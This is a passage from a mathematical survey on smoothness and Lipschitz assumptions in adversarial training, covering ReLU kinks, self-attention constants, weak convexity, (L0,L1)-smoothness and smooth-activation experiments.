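Even so, papers seldom report values for trained networks; the 2022 stability analysis of adversarial training, for example, reports none. One obstacle is that the mixed derivative is evaluated at a single input, so a careful study has to repeat the procedure for many images and at many stages of training. Without such measurements, nobody can tell whether the predicted jump of $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ in the training gradient is large or negligible for a given network.

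### The duality between inputs and weights

The first layer of a fully connected network links the two kinds of constant, because it combines the input and the weights in a product $z=Wx$. Let $g=\nabla_zf$ be the gradient with respect to the result. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_Wf=g\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_xf=W^\top g .$$

Both gradients contain $g$, so $\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\|\nabla_Wf\|$. If changing the first layer's weights has little effect on the loss, then changing the input also has little effect, unless $\|W\|$ is large compared with $\|x\|$.

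Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, use this duality to relate the input gradient to curvature in the parameters. For squared loss near a stationary point, they bound the average of $\|\nabla_xf\|^2$ over the training data by

$$\frac{\|W\|^2}{x_{\min}^2}\cdot2f_{\max}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

up to a remainder that is small when the loss is small. Here $x_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest training input, $f_{\max}$ the largest training loss and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Averaging over the data does not hide curvature in this sum as it does in the top eigenvalue, because the trace of an average is the average of the traces. One can estimate it as the mean of $v^\top Hv$ over vectors $v$ with random entries of $\pm1$.

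In their experiments on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, with some training labels randomised, the average input slope and the trace both rose with network width until the network could just fit the training data, and then fell. This agrees with the bound but does not confirm its mechanism, since an upper bound allows the input slope to stay low while the trace rises. The networks were also convolutional, and the simple formula for $\nabla_Wf$ changes when a layer reuses its weights across the image.

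The duality extends to second derivatives. Moving the input from $x$ to $x+tu$ has the same effect on $z$ as keeping $x$ and adding $t\,Wux^\top/\|x\|^2$ to the weights. The curvature along $u$ in input space therefore equals the curvature along that weight change, whose length is at most $\|W\|/\|x\|$ per unit of $t$. If $\lambda$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to $W$ for this one example, then

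$$\|\nabla^2_{xx}f(\theta,x)\|\le\frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\,\lambda .$$

For a CIFAR10 image with all pixels at 0.5, $\|x\|$ is 27.7. If $\|W\|=3$ and $\lambda=200$, the curvature in the input is at most 2.3. Rescaling the layers does not change this bound, because $\|W\|^2$ and $\lambda$ change by reciprocal factors. The bound holds only at the given $x$ and $\theta$, and $\lambda$ must come from the loss on that single example. The eigenvalue near $2/\eta$ at the edge of stability comes from the average loss and can be far lower.

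For the mixed derivative, let $q$ be the norm of the second derivative of the loss with respect to $z$, so that $\lambda=q\|x\|^2$. Differentiating $g\,x^\top$ with respect to $x$ shows that the part of $N$ belonging to the first layer has norm at most

$$q\,\|W\|\,\|x\|+\|g\| .$$

In the logistic example, $q=1/4$, both lengths are 10 and $\|g\|=1/2$, so the formula gives 25.5, while the true value is about 25.0. In a deeper network, the weights of later layers also contribute to $L_{\theta x}$, and the formula does not cover those contributions.

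## Networks that break the assumption, and what then happens to the guarantees

Estimating a smoothness constant makes sense only if the constant is finite. In networks with ReLU units or max-pooling, it is infinite because the gradient jumps. Smooth activations remove the jumps, but the constant still grows without limit as the weights grow. In the self-attention layers of transformers, it also grows without limit as the inputs grow.

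### Kinks from ReLU and max-pooling

A single ReLU unit with a bias, $\max(0,\theta x+b)$ with scalar $\theta$, $b$ and $x$, breaks the assumption. When $\theta x+b$ is negative, the output and both gradients are zero. When it is positive, the gradient is $\theta$ with respect to the input and $(x,1)$ with respect to the parameters. Both gradients jump where $\theta x+b$ changes sign. An arbitrarily small change in either the input or the parameters can cross that boundary, so all four smoothness constants are infinite.

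Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, also has a discontinuous gradient. The gradient of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ switches between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ where the two values tie, a jump of $\sqrt2$. Since $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, a max-pooling layer contains ReLUs, so replacing the network's activations with smooth ones does not remove the discontinuity while the pooling remains.

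### Why a larger penalty does not help

The penalty method of Sinha and colleagues needs a penalty above $L_{xx}$ to make the inner maximisation concave. With a ReLU no penalty is large enough. Consider

$$h(x)=\max(0,x)-\gamma x^2 .$$

A concave function's value at the midpoint of an interval is at least the average of its values at the endpoints. Here $h(0)=0$, but the average of $h(t)$ and $h(-t)$ is $\tfrac t2-\gamma t^2$, which is positive whenever $0<t<1/(2\gamma)$. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks this range of $t$ but never removes it, so $h$ is not concave however large $\gamma$ is.

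The damage in this example is limited. Suppose the original input is $-a$, to the left of the kink, and the penalty is $\gamma(x+a)^2$. The slope there is zero, so gradient ascent stays at $-a$ and returns the value 0. If $a<1/(4\gamma)$, there is a higher maximum of $1/(4\gamma)-a$ on the other side of the kink. At $\gamma=5$, the attack fails only for inputs within 0.05 of the kink, and its result is at most 0.05 below the maximum. A real network has many kinks, and this example gives no comparable bound on their combined effect.

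Finding the worst input under a hard budget can be intractable. Sinha and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for some ReLU networks when the budget is box-shaped, such as $\ell_\infty$. They rely on a proof by Katz and colleagues that ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

To encode 3-SAT as a search for the worst input, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let the adversary set each input coordinate anywhere between 0 and 1. The function $|2a-1|$, a sum of two ReLU units, reaches its maximum of 1 only at $a=0$ and $a=1$. At these values, $1-\max(0,c-a-b)$ equals 1 if the clause above holds and 0 if it does not. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the adversary maximizes the sum of all the clause functions plus $m$ times the sum of $|2a-1|$ over all the variables.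 This total reaches $m(n+1)$ if the clauses are satisfiable, and otherwise never exceeds $m(n+1)-1$. An algorithm that always finds the worst input could therefore solve 3-SAT.

Sinha and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer smooth activations, but the problem is still hard without the kinks. The softplus function $\log(1+e^{\beta u})/\beta$ is smooth and exceeds $\max(0,u)$ by at most $\log 2/\beta$. If $\beta$ is large enough, replacing every ReLU with softplus changes the total by less than one half, and we can still tell from the worst input whether the clauses are satisfiable. Smoothness makes the search easy only when combined with a penalty above $L_{xx}$, and $L_{xx}$ grows with $\beta$. The lemma is also about the hardest networks, so it doesn't establish how hard the search is for a trained one.

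### A counterexample for ReLU training

On the parameter side, Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, gives a minimal counterexample. It has one ReLU unit, one example with input $x$ and target $y$, and the loss

$$f=\tfrac12\big(\max(0,s)-y\big)^2,\qquad s=wx+b .$$

The gradient with respect to $(w,b)$ is zero for $s<0$ and $(s-y)(x,1)$ for $s>0$, so it jumps by $|y|\,\|(x,1)\|$ at the kink, $s=0$. For $x=y=1$, two parameter vectors 0.0028 apart can have gradients that differ by 1.41. The ratio of the gradient difference to the parameter distance is then about 500, and it grows without bound as the two vectors approach each other from opposite sides of the kink.

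The counterexample requires a nonzero target, because with $y=0$ the loss is $\tfrac12\max(0,s)^2$, which is smooth. In a larger network, the jump at a unit's kink is proportional to the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so it is small for examples that the network already fits well. The counterexample is also compatible with approximate smoothness, because its gradient changes by at most $\|(x,1)\|^2$ per unit of distance, apart from one jump of fixed size.

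Katende also considers the common workaround of proving a theorem for a smooth substitute and reading it as a statement about ReLU. The substitute's smoothness constant must go to infinity as it approaches the ReLU. For softplus with $x=y=1$, the constant is at least 49 at $\beta=100$ and about 5,000 at $\beta=10{,}000$. (The general proof drops a term that can partly cancel the curvature, but that term stays bounded and the conclusion holds.)

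Katende proposes replacing global smoothness with a condition on the update map $T(\theta)=\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta f$. On a region that contains the whole training run, $T$ must be locally Lipschitz, and its generalised derivatives (the limits of ordinary derivatives at nearby points, and weighted averages of those limits) must have norm at most $\rho$. Each step then multiplies the distance between two runs that stay in the region by at most $\rho$, so the runs converge towards each other if $\rho<1$.

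This condition does not deal with the kinks, because $T$ contains the gradient and so jumps wherever the gradient does. Katende concedes that the condition fails when a run crosses a kink. If $T$ is Lipschitz on a region, then $\nabla_\theta f=(\theta-T(\theta))/\eta$ is Lipschitz there too, so the proposal amounts to ordinary smoothness on a smaller set. The counterexample also never satisfies $\rho<1$, because a change in $(w,b)$ perpendicular to $(x,1)$ leaves $s$ unchanged, so gradient descent never shrinks that change.

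Katende shows in the note that no global smoothness constant exists, but says explicitly that this does not make ReLU training unstable. Katende also asserts that typical training runs cannot avoid crossing kinks, but the paper cited for this is about how gradient descent avoids saddle points and does not study activation boundaries.

### Weights without a limit

A network with smooth activations has no kinks, but its loss still behaves much like a polynomial in the weights, because each layer multiplies the signal by its weights. For $k$ linear layers that all multiply by the same weight $w$, with input 1, target 0 and squared loss, the loss is $\tfrac12w^{2k}$ and its second derivative is $k(2k-1)w^{2k-2}$. With three layers, the second derivative is 15 at $w=1$ and 240 at $w=2$. With ten layers, it rises from 190 to about 50 million. Saturating activations slow this growth but don't stop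 it. For example, the curvature of $a\tanh(bx)$ with respect to $b$ is still proportional to $a$.

The convergence theorem of Sinha and colleagues requires one set of smoothness constants to hold over the whole parameter space. Taken literally, it covers no network with several trained layers, although they write that sigmoid or ELU activations make it applicable to deep learning. Even in one-dimensional logistic regression, where $L_{xx}$ is $\theta^2/4$, a penalty of $\gamma=2$ guarantees concavity only while $|\theta|<2.83$, so a penalty that is large enough at the start of training can become too small as $|\theta|$ grows.

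Restricting the Lipschitz constants to parameters whose loss is no higher than at the start does not always make them finite. For the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, this set of parameters is unbounded. Multiplying $a$ and dividing $b$ by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, but the curvature grows without limit as the factor increases.

Regularisation can keep the curvature bounded wherever the loss is bounded. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) proves that, for a simple transformer with one attention layer and an $\ell_2$ penalty, the norm of the Hessian is at most $H_0+H_1(f-f^*)$, where $f$ is the loss, $f^*$ is its lowest possible value, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ are constants. The two-weight example cannot satisfy such an inequality, because its curvature is unbounded where the loss is zero.

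### Self-attention

A self-attention layer takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them, multiplied by a trained matrix $V$. In the standard version, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is proportional to $\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_j)$, where $A$ combines two other trained matrices.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow when the tokens are single numbers, $V=1$ and $A$ is a number $q>0$. If $x_i=0$, all the weights are equal and the output is the mean of the tokens. The derivative of this output with respect to $x_i$ is

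$$q\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\frac1n .$$

When $x_i$ moves away from zero, the weights shift towards the tokens at one end, and the output changes faster the more spread out the tokens are. For $q=1$ and the tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$, the derivative is 1 at $s=1$, 67 at $s=10$ and 6,667 at $s=100$. The layer is not smooth either, because the derivative of a smooth function would grow at most linearly with $s$, and this one grows quadratically.

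Kim and colleagues connect this to training. In a character-level language model with a fixed learning rate, standard attention failed to train with more than ten layers. A Lipschitz variant, which computes attention weights from distances between tokens, trained stably with 18 layers.

Any continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on a closed and bounded set, so bounding the inputs restores a finite constant. Kim and colleagues warn that the constant may be too large to help, and that the inputs of each later layer lie in a set that depends on the earlier layers' weights. Normalisation layers solve the second problem. They rescale each token before attention, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that the rescaled tokens lie within a radius $R$ that depends only on the normalisation layer's own parameters. On that ball, they bound the Lipschitz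 constant of attention by

$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Castin and colleagues estimate a lower bound on $\|A\|R^2$ of between 100 and 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. With $\|A\|R^2=100$ and $\|V\|=1$, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 3,500 for 100 tokens and 35,000 for 10,000. A matching lower bound confirms that the constant grows like $\sqrt n$ in the worst case, but this lower bound is only about 10 for 100 tokens, so the size of the constant remains very uncertain. Castin and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant on sequences of up to 100 tokens. It grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ on ordinary text and like $\sqrt n$ on inputs they constructed to make it large. In pretrained GPT-2, however, growth on ordinary text could exceed $\sqrt n$, apparently because the size of the model's normalised tokens varied with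 sequence length.

Layer normalisation divides each token by the standard deviation of its coordinates, so its slope goes to infinity as the coordinates become equal. Implementations therefore add a small constant $\omega$ to the variance. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives the resulting Lipschitz constant as $\omega^{-1/2}(d^2-2)/d$ times the layer's largest scale factor, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For $\omega=10^{-5}$, $d=768$ and a scale factor of 1, this is about 243,000. The factor $(d^2-2)/d$ is unnecessary in the Euclidean norm, where the constant is about 316.

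Normalisation makes the Lipschitz constant of attention finite for fixed weights, but not small. If a network has twelve attention layers with a constant of 3,500 each, and each is preceded by a normalisation layer with a constant of 316, the product of these constants is about $10^{72}$.

### Transformer bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers confirm that bounded inputs and weights are enough for finite constants. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that every existing upper bound for standard attention restricts the inputs to a bounded set. *Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps* (2026) comes closest to the four-constant assumption. It treats depth as continuous time and proves that attention is Lipschitz in its inputs and weights, and that its derivative with respect to the input is smooth. The constants depend only on the radius $R$ of the inputs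 and a bound $M$ on the weights, not on the dimension. However, the tokens can spread to a radius of $e^MR$ as they pass through the network, or about 148 times $R$ at $M=5$.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer's output is Lipschitz in its parameters, with the same constant for inputs of every length. The result requires the weights to lie in a closed and bounded set and $\omega$ to be positive. It bounds how fast the output changes but not how fast the gradient changes, so it does not give $L_{\theta\theta}$.

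*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) tightens the local Lipschitz bound by using the attention weights at the given input. The weights are most sensitive when a token divides its attention equally between two others, and barely sensitive when one token receives nearly all of it. A certificate would need such a bound throughout a neighbourhood of the input, because the weights change within it.

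These constants can become very large in a useful model. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters while limiting the norm of every weight matrix. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. The model with this higher bound had a largest activation of 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 for the baseline, so it operated far from the worst case that the bound describes.

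Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that transformers with a built-in Lipschitz constraint can still approximate a broad class of functions. Their approximation guarantee does not depend on the number of tokens.

### What remains of each guarantee

The table separates two kinds of network. Transformers with smooth activations and normalised inputs belong in the last column, with especially large constants.

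| Guarantee | ReLU or max-pooling | Smooth activations |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence to a stationary point | Void; a weaker result holds in the limit, without a rate | True while the weights stay bounded, often too weak |
| Stability bounds | Altered, with an extra term even without an adversary | True while the weights stay bounded, usually too weak |
| Distributional certificate | The inequality holds, but gradient ascent may not compute it correctly | True if the penalty exceeds a proven bound on $L_{xx}$, often weak |
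| Curvature certificate | Void | True, but weak unless training keeps the curvature low |

The Moreau envelope argument for convergence, which Cao and colleagues used to handle the kinks that the adversary creates, does not extend to every ReLU network. The slope of the loss increases at those kinks, but a ReLU inside the network can also create kinks where the slope decreases. In Katende's example with $y>0$, the slope of the loss in $s$ drops from 0 to $-y$ at the kink, and adding a parabola cannot make such a function convex.

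Dereich and colleagues survey convergence proofs that use generalised gradients and cover ReLU networks. These proofs typically show that training approaches points where zero is among the generalised gradients, but give no convergence rate. This notion of stationarity is weak, since it holds even at the maximum of $-|\theta|$ and at any parameter setting where a ReLU network outputs zero for every training example because all its units are off.

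The stability bounds still hold with an additional drift term. Two runs on opposite sides of a ReLU's kink receive different gradients on the same example, however close their parameters are. For a unit with output weight 1, a CIFAR10-sized image with all pixels at 0.5, and logistic loss, the gradient jumps by about 13.9 if the network's score is zero at the kink. The adversary's jump in the earlier logistic example was at least 1.74. Both figures are illustrations, not measurements of trained networks, but they raise a difficulty for the theory of robust overfitting. In that theory, the adversary's kinks cause a gap that more data does not close. But ReLU networks also have kinks in ordinary training, which rarely overfits as badly.

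The distributional certificate needs smoothness only for its computation, and a Lipschitz constant can replace that computation. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of input, the adversary gains at most $Kr-\tfrac\gamma2r^2$ by moving an input a distance $r$, and this is never more than $K^2/(2\gamma)$. Inserting this into the certificate and choosing the best $\gamma$ gives

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P f(\theta,x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P_0}f(\theta,x)+K\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

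For $K=3$ and $\rho=0.02$, the average loss can rise by at most 0.6. This bound holds for ReLU networks, but it is only as tight as the proven $K$. Sinha and colleagues' companion theorem, on the distance to the worst inputs, has no such substitute for ReLU networks, because a kink can make the worst input change abruptly.

Curvature certificates fail outright, and they fail dangerously if someone measures the curvature instead of proving a bound. Take the margin

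$$m(x)=1-0.1x-10\max(0,x-0.1)$$

at the input 0. Its second derivative is zero at every point except the kink at 0.1, so sampled Hessians would suggest $K=0$. The certificate would then report a radius of $m/g=1/0.1=10$, yet the margin reaches zero at $x=0.198$. A Lipschitz certificate with the correct constant of 10.1 gives a valid radius of 0.099.

### Whether the kinks matter in practice

The usual defence of the smoothness assumption is that kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen point has zero probability of lying on one. This answers the worry that the gradient is undefined at a kink, since training code almost never has to evaluate it there.

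Smoothness, however, compares the gradients at two points, and the line between them can cross a kink even if neither point lies on it. Gradient descent on $|\theta|$ can cross the kink at every step. The measure-zero defence works for Lipschitz constants because a Lipschitz function is the integral of its slope, and a set of measure zero does not affect an integral. It fails for smoothness because the integral of a ReLU network's second derivative omits every jump in its slope, as in the margin example.

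The defence is much stronger for a loss averaged over many examples. Suppose the loss on example $x$ is $\max(0,x+b)$, with $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The average loss has slope $(1+b)/2$ in $b$ for $b$ between $-1$ and $1$, so it is smooth there with constant $1/2$. With 50,000 training examples, the slope rises in 50,000 jumps of 0.00002 each, which should barely affect gradient descent on the full data set. Averaging may therefore provide a usable smoothness constant in the parameters for full-batch training. It does not help the worst-case stability proofs, which compare two runs on a single example, or the certificates, which concern a single network at a single input.

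The usual success of training with ReLUs does not show that the conditions of the descent lemma nearly hold. Cohen and colleagues successfully trained smooth tanh networks with step sizes larger than the lemma allows, so training can succeed even when those conditions fail.

There is some evidence that a theorem about an idealised model can still predict how real networks behave. In a toy experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the decision boundary was nearly symmetric with ELU and irregular with ReLU, which agrees with their theory. The growth of attention's Lipschitz constant with sequence length also agrees with theory, although on ordinary text it was mostly slower than the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected CIFAR10 networks, both with 45% clean accuracy, whose Lipschitz bounds were 15 and 7,619. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under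 attack, though the two also used different optimisers. Apart from the toy experiment, these results concern Lipschitz constants, not smoothness.

The softplus substitute casts doubt on whether smoothness constants predict the size of any effect. A softplus unit differs from a ReLU by at most 0.007 at $\beta=100$ and by at most 0.00007 at $\beta=10{,}000$. Networks built with either value should behave almost identically in training and under attack, but the smoothness constant in Katende's example, and any bound proportional to it, would be a hundred times larger at the higher value.

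## Weaker conditions and smoother networks

When a network's smoothness constants are infinite or too large to use, one can prove the theorem from a weaker condition or change the network until the original condition holds.

### Semi-smoothness of very wide networks

Wang and colleagues concede that ReLU and max-pooling break the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem, but their convergence proof still uses finite values of $L_{\theta\theta}$, $L_{\theta x}$ and $L_{x\theta}$. They write that the "semi-smoothness" of very wide networks helps justify these constants, citing several results. One of the cited papers, *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018), studies ReLU networks with random initial weights.

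Let $F(\theta)$ be the squared loss summed over the training data, $m$ the width of the layers, and $\|d\|$ the largest spectral norm of the change to any layer. With high probability, for all weights near the initial ones and all small steps $d$,

$$F(\theta+d)\le F(\theta)+\langle\nabla F(\theta),d\rangle+a\sqrt{F(\theta)}\,\|d\|+b\,\|d\|^2 .$$

For a fixed depth and data set, $a$ grows like $\sqrt{m\log m}$ and $b$ like $m$. Without the term in $a$, the inequality would be the descent lemma. Approximate smoothness leads to a similar extra term, but here the term shrinks as the training loss falls. The quadratic term is larger once $\|d\|$ exceeds $a\sqrt F/b$, which is of order $\sqrt{F\log m/m}$. This threshold shrinks as the network gets wider, so the inequality comes closer to the descent lemma.

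However, they do not become smooth. In a companion theorem, moving the weights a distance $\omega$ from their initial values changes the gradient of the network's output by at most a fraction of order $\omega^{1/3}$, for a fixed depth and up to logarithmic factors. As $\omega$ falls from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$, $\omega^{1/3}$ falls only from 0.1 to 0.01, so the bound on the change per unit of distance rises from 100 to 10,000, whereas a Lipschitz condition would keep it fixed.

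The result gives Wang and colleagues little support. It covers only weights near initialisation, in networks whose width is a large polynomial in the number of examples. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song say that training in practice often leaves this region, although the loss still fell along the negative gradient in their plots for networks trained on CIFAR10. The theorem also assumes fixed training inputs, while adversarial training replaces them at every step with inputs that depend on the current weights.

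Semi-smoothness does not limit how either gradient changes with the input. At best, it can replace $L_{\theta\theta}$ early in training, but the proof also requires $L_{\theta x}$, $L_{x\theta}$ and strong concavity.

### Convergence from weak convexity

Cao and colleagues used the Moreau envelope to prove convergence without assuming that $f(\theta,x)$ is concave in $x$. This works because, if $f$ is $L_{\theta\theta}$-smooth in $\theta$, adding $\tfrac12L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta\|^2$ to the adversarial loss $\phi(\theta)=\max_x f(\theta,x)$ makes it convex.

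To prove this, fix an input $x$ and let

$$h_x(\theta)=f(\theta,x)+\frac{L_{\theta\theta}}2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

By the descent lemma, $f$ falls below its tangent plane at $\theta$ by at most $\tfrac12L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$ at any other point $\theta'$. The added parabola rises above its own tangent plane by exactly this amount. The sum $h_x$ therefore never falls below a tangent plane, which makes it convex. Now let $H(\theta)$ be the maximum of $h_x(\theta)$ over the allowed inputs. For any $t$ between 0 and 1,

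$$h_x(t\theta_1+(1-t)\theta_2)\le t\,h_x(\theta_1)+(1-t)\,h_x(\theta_2)\le t\,H(\theta_1)+(1-t)\,H(\theta_2).$$

This holds for every $x$, including the one that maximises the left-hand side, so $H$ is convex. Since the parabola does not depend on $x$, $H(\theta)$ equals $\phi(\theta)+\tfrac12L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta\|^2$.

A function with this property is weakly convex. For example, $|\cos\theta|$ is the maximum of $\cos\theta$ and $-\cos\theta$, which both have smoothness constant 1. It is neither smooth nor convex, but $|\cos\theta|+\tfrac12\theta^2$ is convex.

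The Moreau envelope turns weak convexity into a convergence theorem. Write $L$ for $L_{\theta\theta}$ and set $\lambda=1/(2L)$, so that

$$\phi_\lambda(\theta)=\min_z\big\{\phi(z)+L\|\theta-z\|^2\big\}.$$

If $z$ is the minimiser, the envelope has gradient $2L(\theta-z)$. Suppose the attack finds an input $\hat x$ whose loss is within $\tau$ of the maximum, and training moves to $\theta^+=\theta-\eta g$ with $g=\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\hat x)$. Using $z$ as a candidate in the minimum that defines $\phi_\lambda(\theta^+)$ gives

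$$\phi_\lambda(\theta^+)\le\phi_\lambda(\theta)-2\eta L\,\langle g,\theta-z\rangle+\eta^2L\|g\|^2 .$$

Two inequalities bound the inner product from below:

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi(z)&\ge f(z,\hat x)\ge\phi(\theta)-\tau+\langle g,z-\theta\rangle-\tfrac L2\|\theta-z\|^2,\\
\phi(\theta)&\ge\phi(z)+\tfrac{3L}2\|\theta-z\|^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The upper line uses the smoothness of $f$ in $\theta$. The lower line holds because the function that $z$ minimises is strongly convex with constant $L$. Adding them gives $\langle g,\theta-z\rangle\ge L\|\theta-z\|^2-\tau$, so a step lowers the envelope by at least $\tfrac\eta2\|\nabla\phi_\lambda(\theta)\|^2$, apart from errors of $2\eta L\tau$ and $\eta^2L\|g\|^2$. If the gradients are never longer than $K$ and the envelope starts $\Delta$ above its lowest value, a step size of $\sqrt{\Delta/(LK^2T)}$ gives

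$$\frac1T\sum_t\|\nabla\phi_\lambda(\theta^t)\|^2\le4K\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}T}+4L\tau .$$

In *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) credit Davis and Drusvyatskiy with the convergence result for stochastic gradient descent on weakly convex functions.

With $L=1$ and $\tau=0.01$, the floor is 0.04, which corresponds to an envelope gradient of length 0.2. The parameters are then within 0.1 of a point where $\phi$ has a generalised gradient of length at most 0.2.

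The proof does not require concavity in $x$, but the attack must come within $\tau$ of the global maximum, which PGD does not guarantee. The result also excludes ReLU networks whose loss is not weakly convex. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) instead drops the smoothness assumption but still assumes that the loss is concave in the adversary's variable.

### A smoothness constant that grows with the gradient

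Weak convexity still requires a finite $L_{\theta\theta}$. A loss is $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth if its curvature may grow with the length of its gradient:

$$\|\nabla^2f(\theta)\|\le L_0+L_1\|\nabla f(\theta)\| .$$

*Convergence of Distributed Adaptive Optimization with Local Updates* (2024) traces the condition to Zhang and co-authors, who proposed it in 2019 to justify gradient clipping, which shortens very long gradients. They also found that the Hessian norm of language models grows linearly with the gradient.

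The function $\theta^4$ has no global smoothness constant, but it satisfies the new condition with $L_0=2$ and $L_1=3$. Gradient descent needs a step size of about $1/(L_0+L_1\|\nabla f\|)$, which limits the length of each move to $1/L_1$. At $\theta=10$ the gradient is 4,000. With a fixed step size of 0.01, gradient descent would jump to $-30$ and then diverge, while with the adjusted step size it moves to about 9.67.

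Some smooth networks violate the condition. For example, the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ has unbounded curvature where its gradient is zero. Kinks also violate the condition, because the gradient jumps there while its norm stays finite.

Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, apply the idea to min-max problems. They let the bounds on both gradients grow, with constants $L_0,L_1$ for the training gradient and $M_0,M_1$ for the attacker's gradient, and they require the bounds only for nearby pairs of points. If the loss is also $\mu$-strongly concave in $x$, the worst input moves by at most

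$$\kappa=\frac{M_0+M_1B}\mu$$

per unit of $\theta$, where $B$ bounds the input gradient at the worst input. The adversarial loss then satisfies the same kind of condition with constants $(1+\kappa)L_0$ and $(1+\kappa)L_1$.

When the adversary has no hard budget, the input gradient vanishes at the worst input, so $B=0$. With a hard budget, the worst input is often on the boundary, and Gao and Liu have to assume that $B$ is finite for all parameters. Even in one-dimensional logistic regression, the input gradient can grow in proportion to $|\theta|$, so this assumption again limits the weights.

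Gao and Liu's algorithm takes one attack step and one parameter step per iteration. The parameter step has a fixed length and follows a running average of past gradients, so a steep region cannot cause a large jump in the weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average gradient length after $T$ steps is of order $(\log(2T/\delta)/T)^{1/4}$. Halving it takes roughly sixteen times as many steps, as under ordinary smoothness. An earlier method by Xian and colleagues needs a number of gradients proportional to $\delta^{-4}$, a factor of $10^8$ at $\delta=0.01$, while the number for Gao and Liu's method grows only logarithmically in $1/\delta$. Gao and Liu's guarantee for the expected gradient is weaker, at order $T^{-1/7}$, so halving that bound takes 128 times as many steps. They tested the algorithm on a distributionally robust problem.

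Jin and colleagues study an adversary that changes the weights of the training examples instead of the examples themselves. It pays a penalty $\gamma$ times a divergence, a measure of how far the new weights are from equal. The expected loss is linear in these weights and the divergence is convex, so the inner problem is concave for every network. By duality, training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta,s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\psi^*\Big(\frac{f(\theta,x)-s}\gamma\Big)\Big]+s$$

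over $\theta$ and an extra number $s$, where the function $\psi^*$ depends on the chosen divergence. For the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\psi^*$ grows quadratically. In their example, a loss that behaves like $\theta^2$ and has smoothness constant 8 turns into an objective that behaves like $\tfrac14\theta^4$ and has no such constant.

The derivative with respect to $s$ controls this growth. Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz constant $G$ and smoothness constant $L$ in $\theta$, and $\psi^*$ has smoothness constant $M$. The curvature of $\mathcal L$ in $\theta$ is at most $MG^2/\gamma+L\,\mathbb E[\psi^{*\prime}]$. Since $\partial\mathcal L/\partial s=1-\mathbb E[\psi^{*\prime}]$, this is no more than

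$$\frac{MG^2}\gamma+L+L\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s}\right| .$$

The objective is therefore $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth, and Jin and colleagues prove that normalised gradient descent with momentum converges. Their quadratic example shows the difficulty, but the theorem does not cover it because its loss is not Lipschitz. The result does not apply to adversaries that perturb inputs, where the inner problem has no such built-in concavity.

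### Adversarial training with smooth activations

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) changed the network instead. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step attacks and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, then measured robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) with 200-step PGD. In an initial experiment, they kept the network's ReLUs but computed gradients as if each had the slope of a softplus with $\beta=10$.

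| Use of the softplus slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| In the attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| In the parameter update | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| In both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

These networks still compute a function with kinks, and all four smoothness constants remain infinite. The gain of 3.9 points must therefore come from better search directions rather than from a loss that satisfies the assumption. Using softplus in the network itself raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU (swish) raised it to 42.3% with a clean accuracy of 69.7%.

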